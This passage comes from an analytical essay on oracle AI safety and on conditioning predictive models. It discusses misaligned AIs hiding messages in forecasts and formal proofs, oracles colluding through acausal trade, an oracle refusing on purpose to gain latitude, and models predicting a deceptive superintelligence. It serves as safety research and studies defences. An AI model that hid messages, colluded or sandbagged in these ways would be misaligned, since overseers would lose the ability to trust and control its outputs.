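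cousin_it proposed a simpler rule. Whenever an oracle with a horizon of N days has an erasure, people stop using oracles for N days. The oracle then predicts a world in which no other oracle answers until the outcome is known, and people can use oracles freely the rest of the time. Customers would lose service after an erasure, but an insurance scheme could compensate them. If 30 days of silence cost them $10 million and the chance of erasure were 1 in 1,000 per question, a fair premium would be $10,000 a question.

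The rule works best for a single oracle with few users. Someone who asks one question a day, with a 30-day horizon and an erasure chance of 1 in 1,000, would spend about 3% of the time in silence. But any other oracle could also carry an AI's influence into the predicted world, so the silence has to cover every oracle. If people around the world asked 1,000 questions a day, they would get about one day of use between 30-day silences. To keep the silence below 10% of the time, the erasure chance would have to be about 1 in 270,000, and it would take about 800 years to collect 1,000 erasure events for training. Asking many questions in each event, as Armstrong and O'Rourke allowed, would ease this shortage of training data.

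### Short horizons and agreed gaps

If an oracle's horizon is only a few minutes, a misaligned AI would have to appear, take over and reward the oracle in that time. Armstrong therefore suggested that oracles with shorter horizons could safely give longer answers. But an AI that already controls the relevant variable could reward the oracle within minutes, and a ten-minute forecast doesn't help someone plan a year of research. Users might try to forecast further ahead by having each oracle predict the next one's answer, but this recreates the chain, because an AI that controls the last answer can influence all the earlier ones.

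Another option is to agree on a date that no oracle's horizon may cover. A misaligned AI that arises after the date then cannot reward any oracle used before the date, so those oracles are safe from that AI. People could still use oracles before the date, but their horizons would have to shorten as it approached. If the date were 1 January, an oracle answering on 1 December could predict at most a month ahead, and one answering on 30 December could predict about a day ahead. The agreement does not protect against a misaligned AI that arises before the date.

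Short horizons and agreed gaps both need worldwide cooperation. If even one oracle answers a question in December about February, an AI released in January could influence the answer. The oracle's readers might then release an AI in December, within the horizon of earlier oracles. cousin_it saw a further problem with a similar rule, that nobody may use an oracle within the horizon of another. Keeping this rule protects only earlier oracles. An oracle used today is safe if people keep the rule in the future, but they will be tempted to bend it because longer or overlapping horizons give them more power. The oracle's answer depends on whether it predicts that they will bend the rule.

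### Shutdown without reward

Armstrong also proposed guarding the oracle with a system that shuts it down, without reward, if an AI takeover seems imminent. The misaligned AI would then have to defeat a shutdown system that humans designed for a different machine. Armstrong thought this system might be easier to protect from an outside AI than from the oracle inside. This is easier for the defenders than switching off an AI that is already trying to escape, but it depends on people noticing the takeover in time.

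Armstrong combined the shutdown with steep discounting, so that early rewards count for much more than late ones. The oracle predicts a variable for every day of the next year and earns a score for each day, but the total becomes final only at the end of the year, and a shutdown cancels it. A misaligned AI can improve only the scores after its takeover, which count for little. He reasoned that the oracle would not risk its large early rewards for them.

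That reasoning assumes that a hidden message can raise the risk of shutdown. In an erasure event nobody reads the answer, so a message doesn't change the risk unless an automatic check looks for one. Discounting still helps, because the message reduces accuracy from the first day. Suppose an honest forecast scores 0.80 a day, and a forecast with a message scores 0.79 until an AI takes over on day 30 and raises that forecast's score to 1. Without discounting, the message earns more reward if the chance of such an AI is above about 5%. If each day's reward counts 10% less than the previous day's, the honest forecast earns more even if the AI is certain to come. If the AI would take over on day 7 instead, the message earns more with the same discounting once the chance exceeds about 10%. Steeper discounting would remove that advantage too, but the oracle would then have little reason to be accurate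 about anything more than a few days away.

### Oracles that refuse trades

Armstrong's earlier *Acausal trade barriers* describes a way to stop trades between AIs that never communicate. In its example, one machine values only paperclips and another values only staples. Each can make one of the items it values or ten of the items the other values. If they reason identically, both will choose ten, so each gets ten of what it wants. To prevent this, Armstrong subtracts from the paperclip machine's reward the number of paperclips that would have existed if that machine had never been switched on. The staple machine would have made its ten paperclips anyway, so cooperating now earns the paperclip machine 10 − 10 = 0, while making its own paperclip earns it 1 − 0 = 1. The staple machine's reward gets the same change, so both stop trading.

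This fails for oracles, because the parties meet afterwards. *"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) distinguishes a partner in another universe from one in the next room, whom the agent will interact with after both have decided. The AI that rewards an oracle can probably look up what the oracle did. If the oracle had never been switched on, the AI would have had nobody to reward, so the subtraction removes nothing and the trade is worth as much as before.

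On 5 December 2019, Armstrong proposed an oracle that refuses all trades. It first works out how the other oracles would respond if it, and anything that reasons like it, gave a default answer such as a blank. Then it holds those responses fixed and chooses its own best answer. In the table above, an oracle whose partner sends no message does best by being honest, so the refusing oracle expects the other to be honest and answers honestly itself.

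An opponent can defeat this design by always sending a message, since the oracle's best reply to a message is to send one too. To prevent this, Armstrong's oracle would have to notice when the opponent adopted that policy, or was built with it, only to force a trade. The design also makes the oracle model the world incorrectly, because the other oracles respond to its real answer and not to the default one. The oracle would even defect against an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. An AI that can improve itself would do better without such a rule, and so would tend to remove it or build successors that lack it.

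The oracle must also know which oracle it is. If it is unsure, it may choose the policy that would be best for all the oracles it could be, which makes the trade possible again. Armstrong thought that its makers could tell it its position in the chain. A commenter doubted that this works for a trained model, whose inputs could in principle come from a simulation run by a distant superintelligence. Adding an instruction to the question would not remove this doubt, because the simulation could include the same instruction.

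*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a more drastic design. The agent reasons causally, but when it makes a decision, it ignores any effect its choice would have on other agents' decisions or on its own later ones. It would have no reason to hide a message to win a reward from an AI, because it treats the AI's decision to give the reward as fixed. This also severely limits what the agent can do, since it would not even see any use in asking a person to open a door. Its designers expect it to be useful mainly for imitating other systems. The protection also depends on the agent's world model correctly identifying which things are agents. If the model represents a person or an AI as a mere mechanism, the agent again takes its influence on them into account. The design also does not stop the agent from faithfully reporting a misaligned AI's text.

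## Answers that leave another AI little room to write

Other proposals limit how much of a misaligned AI's writing can reach a reader, in case such an AI has written part of the prediction. With a low-bandwidth oracle, an AI that controls the answer can only pick an item from a short list. In one of his sample questions for the 2019 contest, Armstrong asked such an oracle which of his friends would surprise him most over the next two weeks. He estimated that this gave the oracle about three bits of influence, equivalent to one choice among eight.

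A short answer can carry more information than it seems to. One contest entry asked which neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster and allowed any combination as an answer, which takes 100 bits if there are 100 neighbourhoods. Another entry asked the oracle to find the most overlooked comment on a forum. Picking one comment out of a million takes only 20 bits, but people would then read the whole comment, and a misaligned AI could have posted it.

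### Asking whether a chance is above 20%

A commenter on Armstrong's November 2019 analysis of oracle chains suggested a yes-or-no question that an AI could rarely influence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a misaligned AI will arise within a month. In an erasure event, people will report at the end of the month whether some line of research has paid off. The oracle would work out the probability of each report and tell people only whether "yes" has a probability above 20%, instead of showing them one report drawn at random.

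Let q be the probability of "yes" in futures without the AI, and a the probability in futures with it. The overall probability is then

P(yes) = 0.99q + 0.01a

The AI can set a anywhere from 0 to 1. If the oracle answers that P(yes) is above 20%, then 0.99q must be more than 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, so q is above 19.2%. If the oracle answers that P(yes) is not above 20%, then 0.99q is at most 0.20, so q is at most 20.2%. The AI can therefore change the answer only when q is between 19.2% and 20.2%. If q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, that happens about one time in a hundred. This range widens as the AI becomes more likely.

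| Chance that the AI writes the report | If the answer is "above 20%", q is above | If the answer is "not above 20%", q is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 25.0% |

In the last row, the AI can almost produce an "above 20%" answer on its own, so the threshold has to be well above the chance that there is an AI.

If two answers would otherwise be about equally likely, an AI that chooses between them gains at most one bit of influence, meaning it can no more than double the chance of anything that depends on the answer, including the arrival of another misaligned AI. The increase can be larger when one answer is less likely than the other. If only one question in 50 would normally get a "yes", an AI that can force a "yes" makes its consequences 50 times as likely.

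Publishing the probability itself would remove much of this protection. An AI in 1% of futures can move P(yes) by up to one percentage point. If the oracle printed ten decimal places, an AI that could calculate as precisely as the oracle would have about 100 million values to choose from, or nearly 27 bits.

The calculation also assumes that the oracle reports what it believes, which an AI offering rewards could change. Suppose the oracle's score is minus the squared error of its probability, so it lies between −1 and 0. In 1% of futures, an AI takes over the scoring machine and gives 0 if the answer was "above 20%" and −1 if it was not. Shifting the reported probability by d to get above 20% lowers the oracle's expected score by 0.99d² because of the other futures and raises it by 0.01 because of these, so the oracle benefits from a shift of up to about 10 percentage points. The AI can now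 decide the one-bit answer whenever q lies between about 10% and 30%, which is far more often than it could without offering rewards.

### Hiding a few messages in noise

A threshold gives the AI no influence over most answers and complete control over a few. To spread this influence out, the same commenter recommended differential privacy, which they had already proposed in the contest.

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. As Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain it, any sequence of answers must be essentially equally likely whether or not a given person's data is in the database. A number ε sets how close to equal the probabilities have to be. For a randomised query Q, any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible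 answers, the definition requires

Pr[Q(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Q(x′) ∈ S]

The contest entry replaces people's records with messages. In an erasure event, people write a message to their past selves. The oracle works out the probability of each possible message, and a program draws 100 of them. Nobody reads the messages. The program answers a question about the whole list, such as how many messages sound panicked, and shifts the answer up or down by a random amount. Suppose misaligned AIs wrote ten of the messages. If altering one message changes the probability of any answer by at most 1%, altering ten changes it by a factor between 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10. If the limit for all ten is a factor of 2, or one bit, each message can change the probability by about 7%, because 2^(1/10) ≈ 1.07.

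According to *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025), the randomness usually comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak. The Laplace noise has scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the true answer. One message can change a count by 1, so Δ = 1. For a total of one bit across ten messages, ε is ln 2 / 10 ≈ 0.069 and the scale is about 14, which gives a typical error of about 20 messages in a list of 100. At 1% per message, the typical error would be about 140, more than the length of the list.

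Drawing more messages does not help, because the number written by AIs grows in proportion. If AIs write 10% of the messages, a one-bit limit makes the typical error about 20% of the list, however long the list is. If they write 1%, the error falls to about 2%, so the method works best when the danger is already small.

Suppose a program sounds an alarm if more than 30 messages seem panicked, and the true number is 25. An AI that can turn ten calm messages into panicked ones raises the chance of an alarm from 0% to 100% without noise, but only from 35% to 65% with the one-bit noise.

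The limit holds whatever people do with the answer. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists this as a basic property of the definition, called post-processing immunity. Suppose people's reaction to the answer would lead to disaster one time in 1,000 if humans had written every message. If AIs wrote ten of the messages, the chance would be at most two in 1,000. Nobody has to recognise the AIs' messages or guess what the AIs want. Reading a raw message offers no such guarantee, because an AI might choose to write a text that humans would almost never write.

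The number of AI messages in the sample also varies by chance. If each message has a 10% probability of being written by an AI, about one sample in 500 will contain 20 or more AI messages, and the factor of 2 becomes a factor of 4 or more. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, because the factors multiply. A one-bit question every month for a year allows a total factor of 2¹² = 4,096. Dwork and Roth describe the general law behind this, which is that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy whatever method is used.

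### What people can still ask

Dai first asked for a fuller explanation of the entry, then objected that the constraint seemed to rule out many desirable uses of counterfactual oracles, including all of his own submissions. A count of panicked messages did not seem very useful to him.

The entry's author replied that any question can be made private by giving each possible answer a weight that shrinks by 1% for every step away from the true answer. But the author accepted that this would completely scramble the messages for someone who wanted to read them. The true list of 100 messages would have a weight of 1, and a list with every message wrong would still have a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Wrong lists vastly outnumber the true one, so the reader would almost certainly get nonsense.

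The author then suggested a question whose answer could be useful even if some messages were false. People in the erased world would send back share prices, and a program would look for a trading policy that makes money even if some of the forecasts are fake. For example, a fund could buy a share only if more than 60 of 100 forecasts show its price rising. If at most ten forecasts are false, at least 51 genuine ones show a rise. A less cautious fund that expects only one false forecast could buy whenever more than 51 show a rise, and would take many opportunities that the first fund missed. The author recognized that whoever is willing to assume the lowest probability of a misaligned AI wins the market. The most influential traders would then have the least protection against false forecasts.

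### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof can be long, but a computer can check every step without trusting whoever wrote it. In the contest, Giammona suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to prove an important theorem in a language that a proof-checking program can read. In an erasure event, the program would accept or reject the proof, and the oracle would get its score at once. A future AI would have no time to come to power and reward the oracle, though an existing one might still break into the checker. The verdict also does not depend on what anyone else writes in the predicted world, as the score for a prediction of next year's forum posts would. Giammona noted that people might be unable to understand the proof and that it might exploit a bug in the checker, which would be less likely if several different checkers had to agree.

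Another contestant assumed that a correct formal proof could not contain a hidden message. Armstrong replied that this was never safe to assume, because he could easily hide messages in a correct proof by adding extra lemmas (intermediate results) and steps. The checker would accept them because they are valid, and people would struggle to tell which ones the proof needed. Even without extra steps, a proof with 1,000 places where either of two orderings would work can encode 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters.

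The commenter Gurkenglas proposed asking the oracle for the shortest proof. The oracle would also have to prove to the checker that no shorter one exists, but people would never see that second proof. An AI could then choose only between proofs of equal length, and another commenter suggested a fixed ordering to remove that choice too. Proving that no shorter proof exists may be too demanding for hard theorems, because the number of shorter candidates to rule out grows exponentially with length. Automated provers also don't naturally write short proofs. In a July discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, one participant remarked that they all seemed to produce very long ones.

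Gurkenglas also devised a limit for questions with many acceptable answers. The oracle submits a program that produces answers at random, along with a proof that no answer comes up more than c times as often as it would in a random draw from all the acceptable ones. Suppose there are 1,024 acceptable answers, all equally likely in a random draw. At c = 1, the program must make them all equally likely too, so the oracle decides only whether to answer, which is one bit. At c = 2, the program can leave out half of them, and at c = 1,024 it can pick a single one. Each doubling of c gives the oracle another bit.

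Like the differential privacy entry, this limits how much more likely an answer can become, here compared with a random draw, so the random draw has to be safe. Gurkenglas doubted that it always would be. For example, careful people might be able to write a safe program that predicts a sequence well, even when a randomly chosen one would be unsafe. Users also have to avoid raising c every time the oracle fails to answer. An oracle that cooperates with itself across questions could refuse on purpose to get c raised, which Gurkenglas called disastrous.

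### Checked proofs and their readers

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues considered machine-checkable proofs as a safeguard for language models that might predict the writing of a misaligned superintelligence. They thought this was unlikely to work because people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI, and any checking system would probably have vulnerabilities, especially if a human ever saw the output.

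Since then, AI systems have become much better at producing proofs that a computer can check. The top system on Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, Axiom Prover, has solved 264. Similar methods apply to software. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a push to rewrite the world's important software so that it is secure by construction. Users can therefore ask for more kinds of checked answers than in 2023, including new theorems and programs that provably meet a specification. But much of what the 2019 contestants wanted, such as research posts and advice from the future, still has no formal test. Neither does a solution to AI alignment, the example Hubinger and colleagues use throughout, because there is no agreed formal statement of what it would have to achieve.

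The same post points out that all this work depends on reliable proof checkers. A misaligned AI could exploit a soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a proof of something false. People also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, a proof that a program never deletes a file does not show that it never sends the file to a stranger.

Even a flawless check of a proof shows only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. The proof might still be unsafe to read, and the theorem might be dangerous to know, for instance if it gives a fast way to break a widely used encryption scheme. An AI could also steer people's work by choosing which true results to supply.

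Readers who want to understand a proof usually need explanations in ordinary language, which the proof checker ignores. A mathematics challenge from Ramanujan Machine requires submitters of formal proofs to comment on each major block and to give an explanation or intuition for every definition and lemma. These rules are sensible for human readers, but an AI writing the comments would have as much room to persuade as in an essay. Readers might also trust the comments more because the checker accepted the accompanying proof.

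People can avoid this risk by never looking at the proof. One contestant suggested using oracles only where a machine can test the answer and no human will read it, for example to recover lost passwords to bitcoin wallets. A program would enter each password directly into the wallet. Similarly, mathematicians could have a program delete the proof and report only whether the checker accepted it. The AI's influence over that report would be at most one bit, since the oracle can only supply a valid proof or fail to. The mathematicians would learn that a conjecture is true but not why, and would lose the new methods that often make a proof valuable.

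For the rest of their analysis, Hubinger and colleagues assume that reading a model's prediction of what a malign superintelligence would say is always fatal. They therefore focus on keeping such an author out of the prediction by asking about circumstances where a human is more likely to have written the text.

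## Language models and the likely author of an extraordinary document, 2020 to 2023

The 2019 contest was about a hypothetical machine, but by 2020 language models could write passable articles. A participant on the Alignment Forum asked what would go wrong if somebody gave a language model Dai's task of writing the forum's best future posts. The participant imagined GPT-N, a larger successor to the existing GPT models that could write blog posts at least as well as a team of human experts. A user would type an opening sentence announcing a series of posts on how to inspect the workings of complex machine learning systems, and the model would write the rest.

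One person put the sentence into an existing model and got some bland definitions of artificial intelligence. Most of the other replies attributed the danger to a flaw in the model. Training might accidentally produce a system with goals of its own, or one that predicts human writing correctly except when the prompt looks like an attempt to automate AI safety research. But one reply described a problem that could arise without such a flaw. To write about misaligned AI, the model may have to work out what a misaligned AI would do, so a post warning about extremely persuasive arguments might include a working example of one. Nobody who replied asked who the most likely author of an unusually good post would be, a question that became central in 2022.

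A language model learns by predicting text that people have already written. Its predictions cannot have influenced that text, so its training needs no erasure events. A counterfactual oracle's erasures happen at random, so they give no evidence about what other AIs exist. A language model's users, however, choose the prompt, which can describe almost any situation, including some that are much more likely if a powerful AI is at work.

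### What a prompt can specify

Conditioning means giving a predictive model some observations and asking what would accompany or follow them. Hubinger and colleagues explain it by comparing a language model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The cameras stand for the whole process that turns events into training text, from people writing things down to programs collecting and filtering web pages. To predict that text well, a model needs some representation of the world behind it. They base their analysis on this account, though they list several others, including that language models might be loose collections of rules of thumb.

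*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jozdien, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes the Earth. A very good model would have to work out how society would have changed by then and how long before impact the transmitters would fail. It would choose among possible worlds by how likely they are, not by how well they serve some goal. Asked for a lot of paperclips, it would describe somebody buying them at a shop, not a machine that turns the planet into paperclips.

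Conditioning also changes what the model infers about the past. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the information that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that the treasure was there yesterday. The inference depends on the model's other information. Given that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model might infer that he went home to his family, or that there was an earthquake if its training data showed that he grew up there.

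A user who wants a language model to predict a world where somebody has solved the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, can only supply text that would be likely in that world, such as a title, a respected author or favourable reviews. The text cannot make it true that somebody in the predicted world has solved the problem. Hubinger and colleagues tried this with a version of GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The label made a claim of success more likely, but the claim could still be false.

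Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, ran into the same limit in trying to describe a trustworthy researcher. His prompt introduces Alice, the world's best alignment researcher, who wants to help. Such text could come from a helpful expert, an overconfident human, or a deceptive AI playing along until it can take over. To rule out the overconfident human, Jermyn added that Alice had solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers had confirmed her solutions. But he noted that Alice could have taken over the world and manipulated both the programs and the researchers. Asking her for some of the proofs and checking them would confirm her ability without showing that she is honest.

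### How an AI becomes the likely author

A user who asks about the distant future can end up reading a misaligned AI's work, because somebody has had time to build such an AI by then. This was the concern in 2019, when the risk depended on how far ahead the prediction looked. A user can also end up reading such work by asking for something that people are unlikely to produce. This can happen even when the prompt describes the present, because the model may attribute the unlikely document to a powerful AI that already exists.

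Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, such a game was most likely played by two exceptional people, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. The most likely author of exceptional work therefore changes once machines overtake people at it. The growing amount of AI text online also makes an AI author more likely, and one GPT-3.5 model had already ended an essay about AI by crediting "an AI writer".

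Mathematics has since changed in a similar way. When Jermyn wrote his prompt, a list of 47 solved open problems suggested an imaginary genius or machine, because nobody had seen a real one that could do this. By late 2026, AI systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so a model trained on recent text should treat such a list as a sign of an AI author. An AI author is not necessarily dangerous, and chess programs, for example, pose no threat to the people who study their games. The concern is greater for alignment research, because a computer cannot check it like a formal proof and a misaligned AI would have a reason to corrupt it.

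A commenter on Jermyn's post applied this reasoning to a much stranger prompt that Jermyn had described, in which the world bans machine learning research in 2000, spends 2% of its output on alignment for two thousand years and publishes a textbook with the solution. The commenter suspected that the most likely explanation for this history was a deceptive AI that had recently taken over and was staging odd events so that people would simulate it. The present world may be safe, but if it has only a tiny chance of leading to the history in the prompt, much of that history's probability will come from worlds that were already different. Someone asked in reply why a scheming AI should be a more likely explanation than humans who happened to do something strange. The answer depends on how unlikely each explanation is.

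### The posterior

Suppose the model gives a 1% probability to a deceptive AI that already exists and would make the world match any condition a user might impose. Call this baseline probability b, and let x be the probability that the observation would occur without such an AI. Since the AI would always produce the observation, Bayes' rule gives

P(AI | observation) = b / (b + (1 − b)x)

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 worlds, the AI exists in 100, and all 100 contain the document described in the prompt. If people alone would produce the document with probability 1%, it also appears in 99 of the other 9,900 worlds. The AI is responsible for the document in about half of the 199 worlds that contain it.

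| Chance that people alone would produce the document | Chance that the deceptive AI is behind it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The observation multiplies the odds that the AI exists by 1/x. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) uses this form of the argument. An AI author is the more likely explanation roughly when x is below the baseline, so the baseline limits how unlikely a condition people can safely ask for. At a baseline of 10%, even an event that people would bring about one time in ten is more likely than not to be the AI's work. Hubinger and colleagues think the baseline could be quite high by the time a model this capable exists, if only because the model would be uncertain about what other AI laboratories are doing.

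The risk of an AI author depends on the model's probabilities, which may differ from the user's. If the user thinks there is a one in ten chance that people would produce a document, but the model's estimate is one in a thousand, the risk is 91% when the user expects 9%. For future events, users could first ask the model for its probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for prompts that describe an altered present.

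The calculation applies even if the model has never seen a superintelligent AI, as long as it gives some probability to one existing. An unlikely achievement raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that models can be expected to start predicting malign superintelligences before any exist. How soon this would matter depends on the probabilities involved. If the baseline probability that an AI is the author is one in a million, a condition that people would satisfy one time in a thousand raises it to only 0.1%.

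x must also include every harmless way the document could come about, and in 2026 these include ordinary AI systems. Suppose mathematicians working alone would prove some famous conjecture this year with probability 0.1%, and known AI systems would prove it with probability 20%. Counting the known systems lowers the chance that a hidden deceptive AI wrote the proof from 91% to about 5%. The spread of capable AIs has made some extraordinary documents less suspicious, though their reliability now depends on the honesty of the ordinary systems that probably wrote them.

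Jokes and fiction are another harmless source of such documents. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would make a good title for an April Fools' post. They suggest ruling this out with more observations, such as news coverage from reliable outlets and signed statements from researchers, but an AI that can fake anything would fake those too. Suppose the chance that people produce a genuine textbook is 0.1%, the chance of a spoof is 5%, and the baseline chance that an AI writes one is 1%. Given only the title, the chance that the AI wrote the textbook is about one in six. Once the extra observations exclude the spoof, that chance rises to 91%, because they have mostly removed harmless explanations.

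If an observation is unlikely enough, the most probable explanation may be that somebody made it up as a prompt for a language model. The model might then continue by writing more of the user's prompt, which would be useless but not dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues expect companies to fix this problem for commercial reasons, which would remove another harmless explanation for the observation.

### Near and distant futures

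Shortening the prediction horizon reduces the risk from a misaligned AI that might arise later, but it can increase the overall risk when the user asks for something difficult. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a full alignment solution is much less likely within a year than within decades, so a model asked to predict one from next year should assign a higher probability to an AI having written it. The invented example below assumes a 1% chance that a deceptive AI already exists and a 2% chance each year that a new one arises. It also assumes that any such AI would publish something that looks like a full solution.

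| Solution appears within | Chance that a deceptive AI exists by then | Chance that people solve it by then, if no such AI exists | Chance that the AI wrote the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 10 years | 19% | 5% | 83% |
| 30 years | 46% | 40% | 68% |

No horizon in the table is safe. The longest one has the lowest risk because the probability of human success rises faster than the probability that the AI exists, and different rates would reverse the order. Asking for less also lowers the risk. If the user only wanted the forum posts that people will probably write next year anyway, x would be close to 1 and the risk would stay near 3%.

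### Whether the AI can foresee the question

The calculation assumes that the AI would match any condition with a probability of about 1. Lucassen and Hubinger stated this as an assumption, and Jermyn objected in the comments that it did a great deal of work. If the AI has to guess what people in another world will ask for, and guesses right with probability p, the odds change by a factor of p/x instead of 1/x. When p is smaller than x, the observation even counts as evidence against the AI. With the 1% baseline, the chance of an AI author becomes:

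| Chance that people alone would produce the document | AI always matches it | AI matches it 10% of the time | AI matches it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

In the middle row, the 50% risk falls to 1%, the same as before the user asked anything. Hubinger and colleagues accepted the point in a footnote to their 2023 paper, where they write that the limit on safe conditions falls in proportion if the AI cannot always match them.

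Jermyn suggested making the question hard to guess. People could devise ten equally useful conditions and pick one at random, so the AI would match the chosen one at most one time in ten. Perhaps a thousand different weather patterns would each push politics in the predicted world in a helpful direction, and people could choose among those.

Lucassen doubted that randomising would help. Suppose four mutually exclusive events would each be useful, and each has a natural probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, an AI matches it with probability 1/4, which doubles the odds that an AI is responsible. But the user could instead ask for a world in which any one of the four happens. That has a natural probability of 1/2, so it also doubles the odds, and randomising gains nothing. Jermyn agreed that the user should choose the least specific condition that works, though Lucassen wanted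 a proof before giving up on randomising altogether.

Their exchange leaves open how easy it is to guess what people want. An AI could easily guess that people would ask for a solution to alignment, and it could publish solutions to many problems at once, since one solution doesn't rule out another. The AI would find it harder to guess which newspaper the prompt will quote, but such an arbitrary detail does not protect the user. If the newspaper has a one in 1,000 chance of covering the story in a world without the AI, and the AI has the same chance of picking that newspaper, the detail doesn't change the odds that the AI wrote the story.

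The AI must also want to match the condition. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that it might want to because it suspects it is in a simulation, or because it would pay in counterfactual mugging, as cousin_it had supposed in 2019. They imagine an AI that already controls the galaxy and regards a thousand years of staged research as a small sacrifice. If only one deceptive AI in ten would try, and the others would never produce the document, the effect is the same as a 10% chance of matching. Jozdien adds that strange prompts might strengthen the motive, because the inhabitants of a less likely predicted world have more evidence that they are in a simulation, and an AI there may act on that evidence.

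### Reading many answers

As with separately drawn oracle messages, even a small risk grows if people read many documents. With a 1% chance that the AI wrote each one, the chance of at least one such document in 100 independent draws is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

As a rule of thumb, Hubinger and colleagues say that if each draw has a probability p of producing the AI's work, people can expect to see it after about 1/p draws. This matters because researchers would probably want many answers. If they keep each prediction short to limit the risk, they have to split a problem into pieces and ask about each one.

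The draws are independent only if the model itself is uncertain whether a deceptive AI exists. Suppose instead that the model can already determine this, but its users cannot and think there is a 1% chance that such an AI exists. Then either every document comes from the AI or none does, so 100 documents carry the same 1% risk as one.

Real cases would probably fall in between. Suppose the users think there is a 90% chance that the model assigns a risk of 0.1% per draw and a 10% chance that it assigns 9.1%, which still averages 1%. Over 100 draws, the chance of meeting the AI is about 10% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second, or about 19% overall.

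A deceptive AI could make the draws less correlated. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the model learns about the world only through the internet, where an AI could hide its traces. The model's average estimate of the probability that the AI exists would stay the same, but the model would be less able to tell worlds with the AI from worlds without it. More of the uncertainty would then be the model's own, so each draw would carry a separate risk.

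Hubinger and colleagues also consider taking a majority vote among several answers. If three independent runs each have a 1% chance of coming from the AI, the chance that it controls at least two is about 0.03%. A program would have to compare the answers, since a person who read all three would be exposed to any the AI wrote. Voting works best for short answers, because two research papers would almost never match word for word. It fails if the answers are strongly correlated, though strong correlation makes repeated sampling safer. The program would also still have to run a prediction of a hostile AI, which might include an attempt to break into the computer.

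Feeding one answer back into the next prompt is riskier than drawing many separate answers. Suppose a user obtains a year of predicted research, then asks the model to predict what would follow if that research had appeared overnight. Each round adds another improbable event. If each event has a natural probability of 10%, then over three rounds x falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, and the risk rises from 9% to 50% to 91%. Hubinger and colleagues expect the risk to stop growing at some point because the model will correctly infer that a predictive model wrote the research. However, the model might then predict the output of a misaligned predictor.

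### A weak model imitating a strong AI

Hubinger and colleagues think a model that predicts a malign AI is dangerous even when it is much less capable than that AI. They compare it to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Trusting that person's advice would be unwise, and hundreds of such people might together threaten humanity's survival. On this view, to be dangerous the model only needs to understand that malign AIs could exist and what they might try.

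The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Hubinger and colleagues' assumption elsewhere that reading such an output is always fatal. A human-level model would write human-level deception, which careful readers sometimes catch. It could still do serious harm with a research plan that hides a flaw, because checking a plan can be harder than writing one. A text that takes control of anyone who reads it is much less plausible. The assumption of fatality best suits a model nearly as capable as the AI it imitates, because the difference between harmful and fatal outputs shrinks as models improve.

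A single adviser who gives bad advice affects one project, but thousands of people can consult copies of the same model and receive research with the same kind of flaw. They might notice the flaw and warn each other, or it might spread into shared practice before anyone looks for it.

### Safe only where the future was already safe

Hubinger and colleagues raise a more general difficulty. If misaligned AIs are unlikely to arise, predicting the future is safe, but people have less need of help. If misaligned AIs are likely to arise, the predicted documents are likely to be their work. The method would then help only when it was less needed, so it would not reduce the overall risk.

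For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a deceptive AI takes over within ten years, and that reading anything it writes is fatal. If a user draws one document from ten years ahead, there is a 20% chance that the AI wrote it. Even if the document solves the alignment problem in every other case, the total risk is still 20%, the same as before.

They answer that the method can reduce risk only if the predicted world is safer than the real one. If the user could find a prompt that cut the probability of an AI author to 5%, and the document still solved the problem, the total risk would fall to 5%. Such a prompt might describe a world that is slow to build powerful AI, but a description that is too unlikely raises that probability again.

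The difficulty also depends on when useful research arrives compared with the danger. If only 4 of the 20 percentage points of risk fall in the first three years, and research from year three is good enough to prevent the later takeovers, a document from year three would reduce the total risk from 20% to 4%. The argument applies fully only if useful research comes no earlier than the AIs it is meant to stop. Lucassen and Hubinger point out another gap in the argument. The researchers in the predicted world only have to write down a genuine solution before the AI begins to interfere, even if they are too late or too powerless to use it.

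The 2023 paper that brought these arguments together received mostly positive reactions but minimal discussion, according to *The Case for Predictive Models* (Hudson, 2024). Hudson, one of the paper's co-authors, suspected that its length was partly responsible.

### The case for taking the risk in 2022

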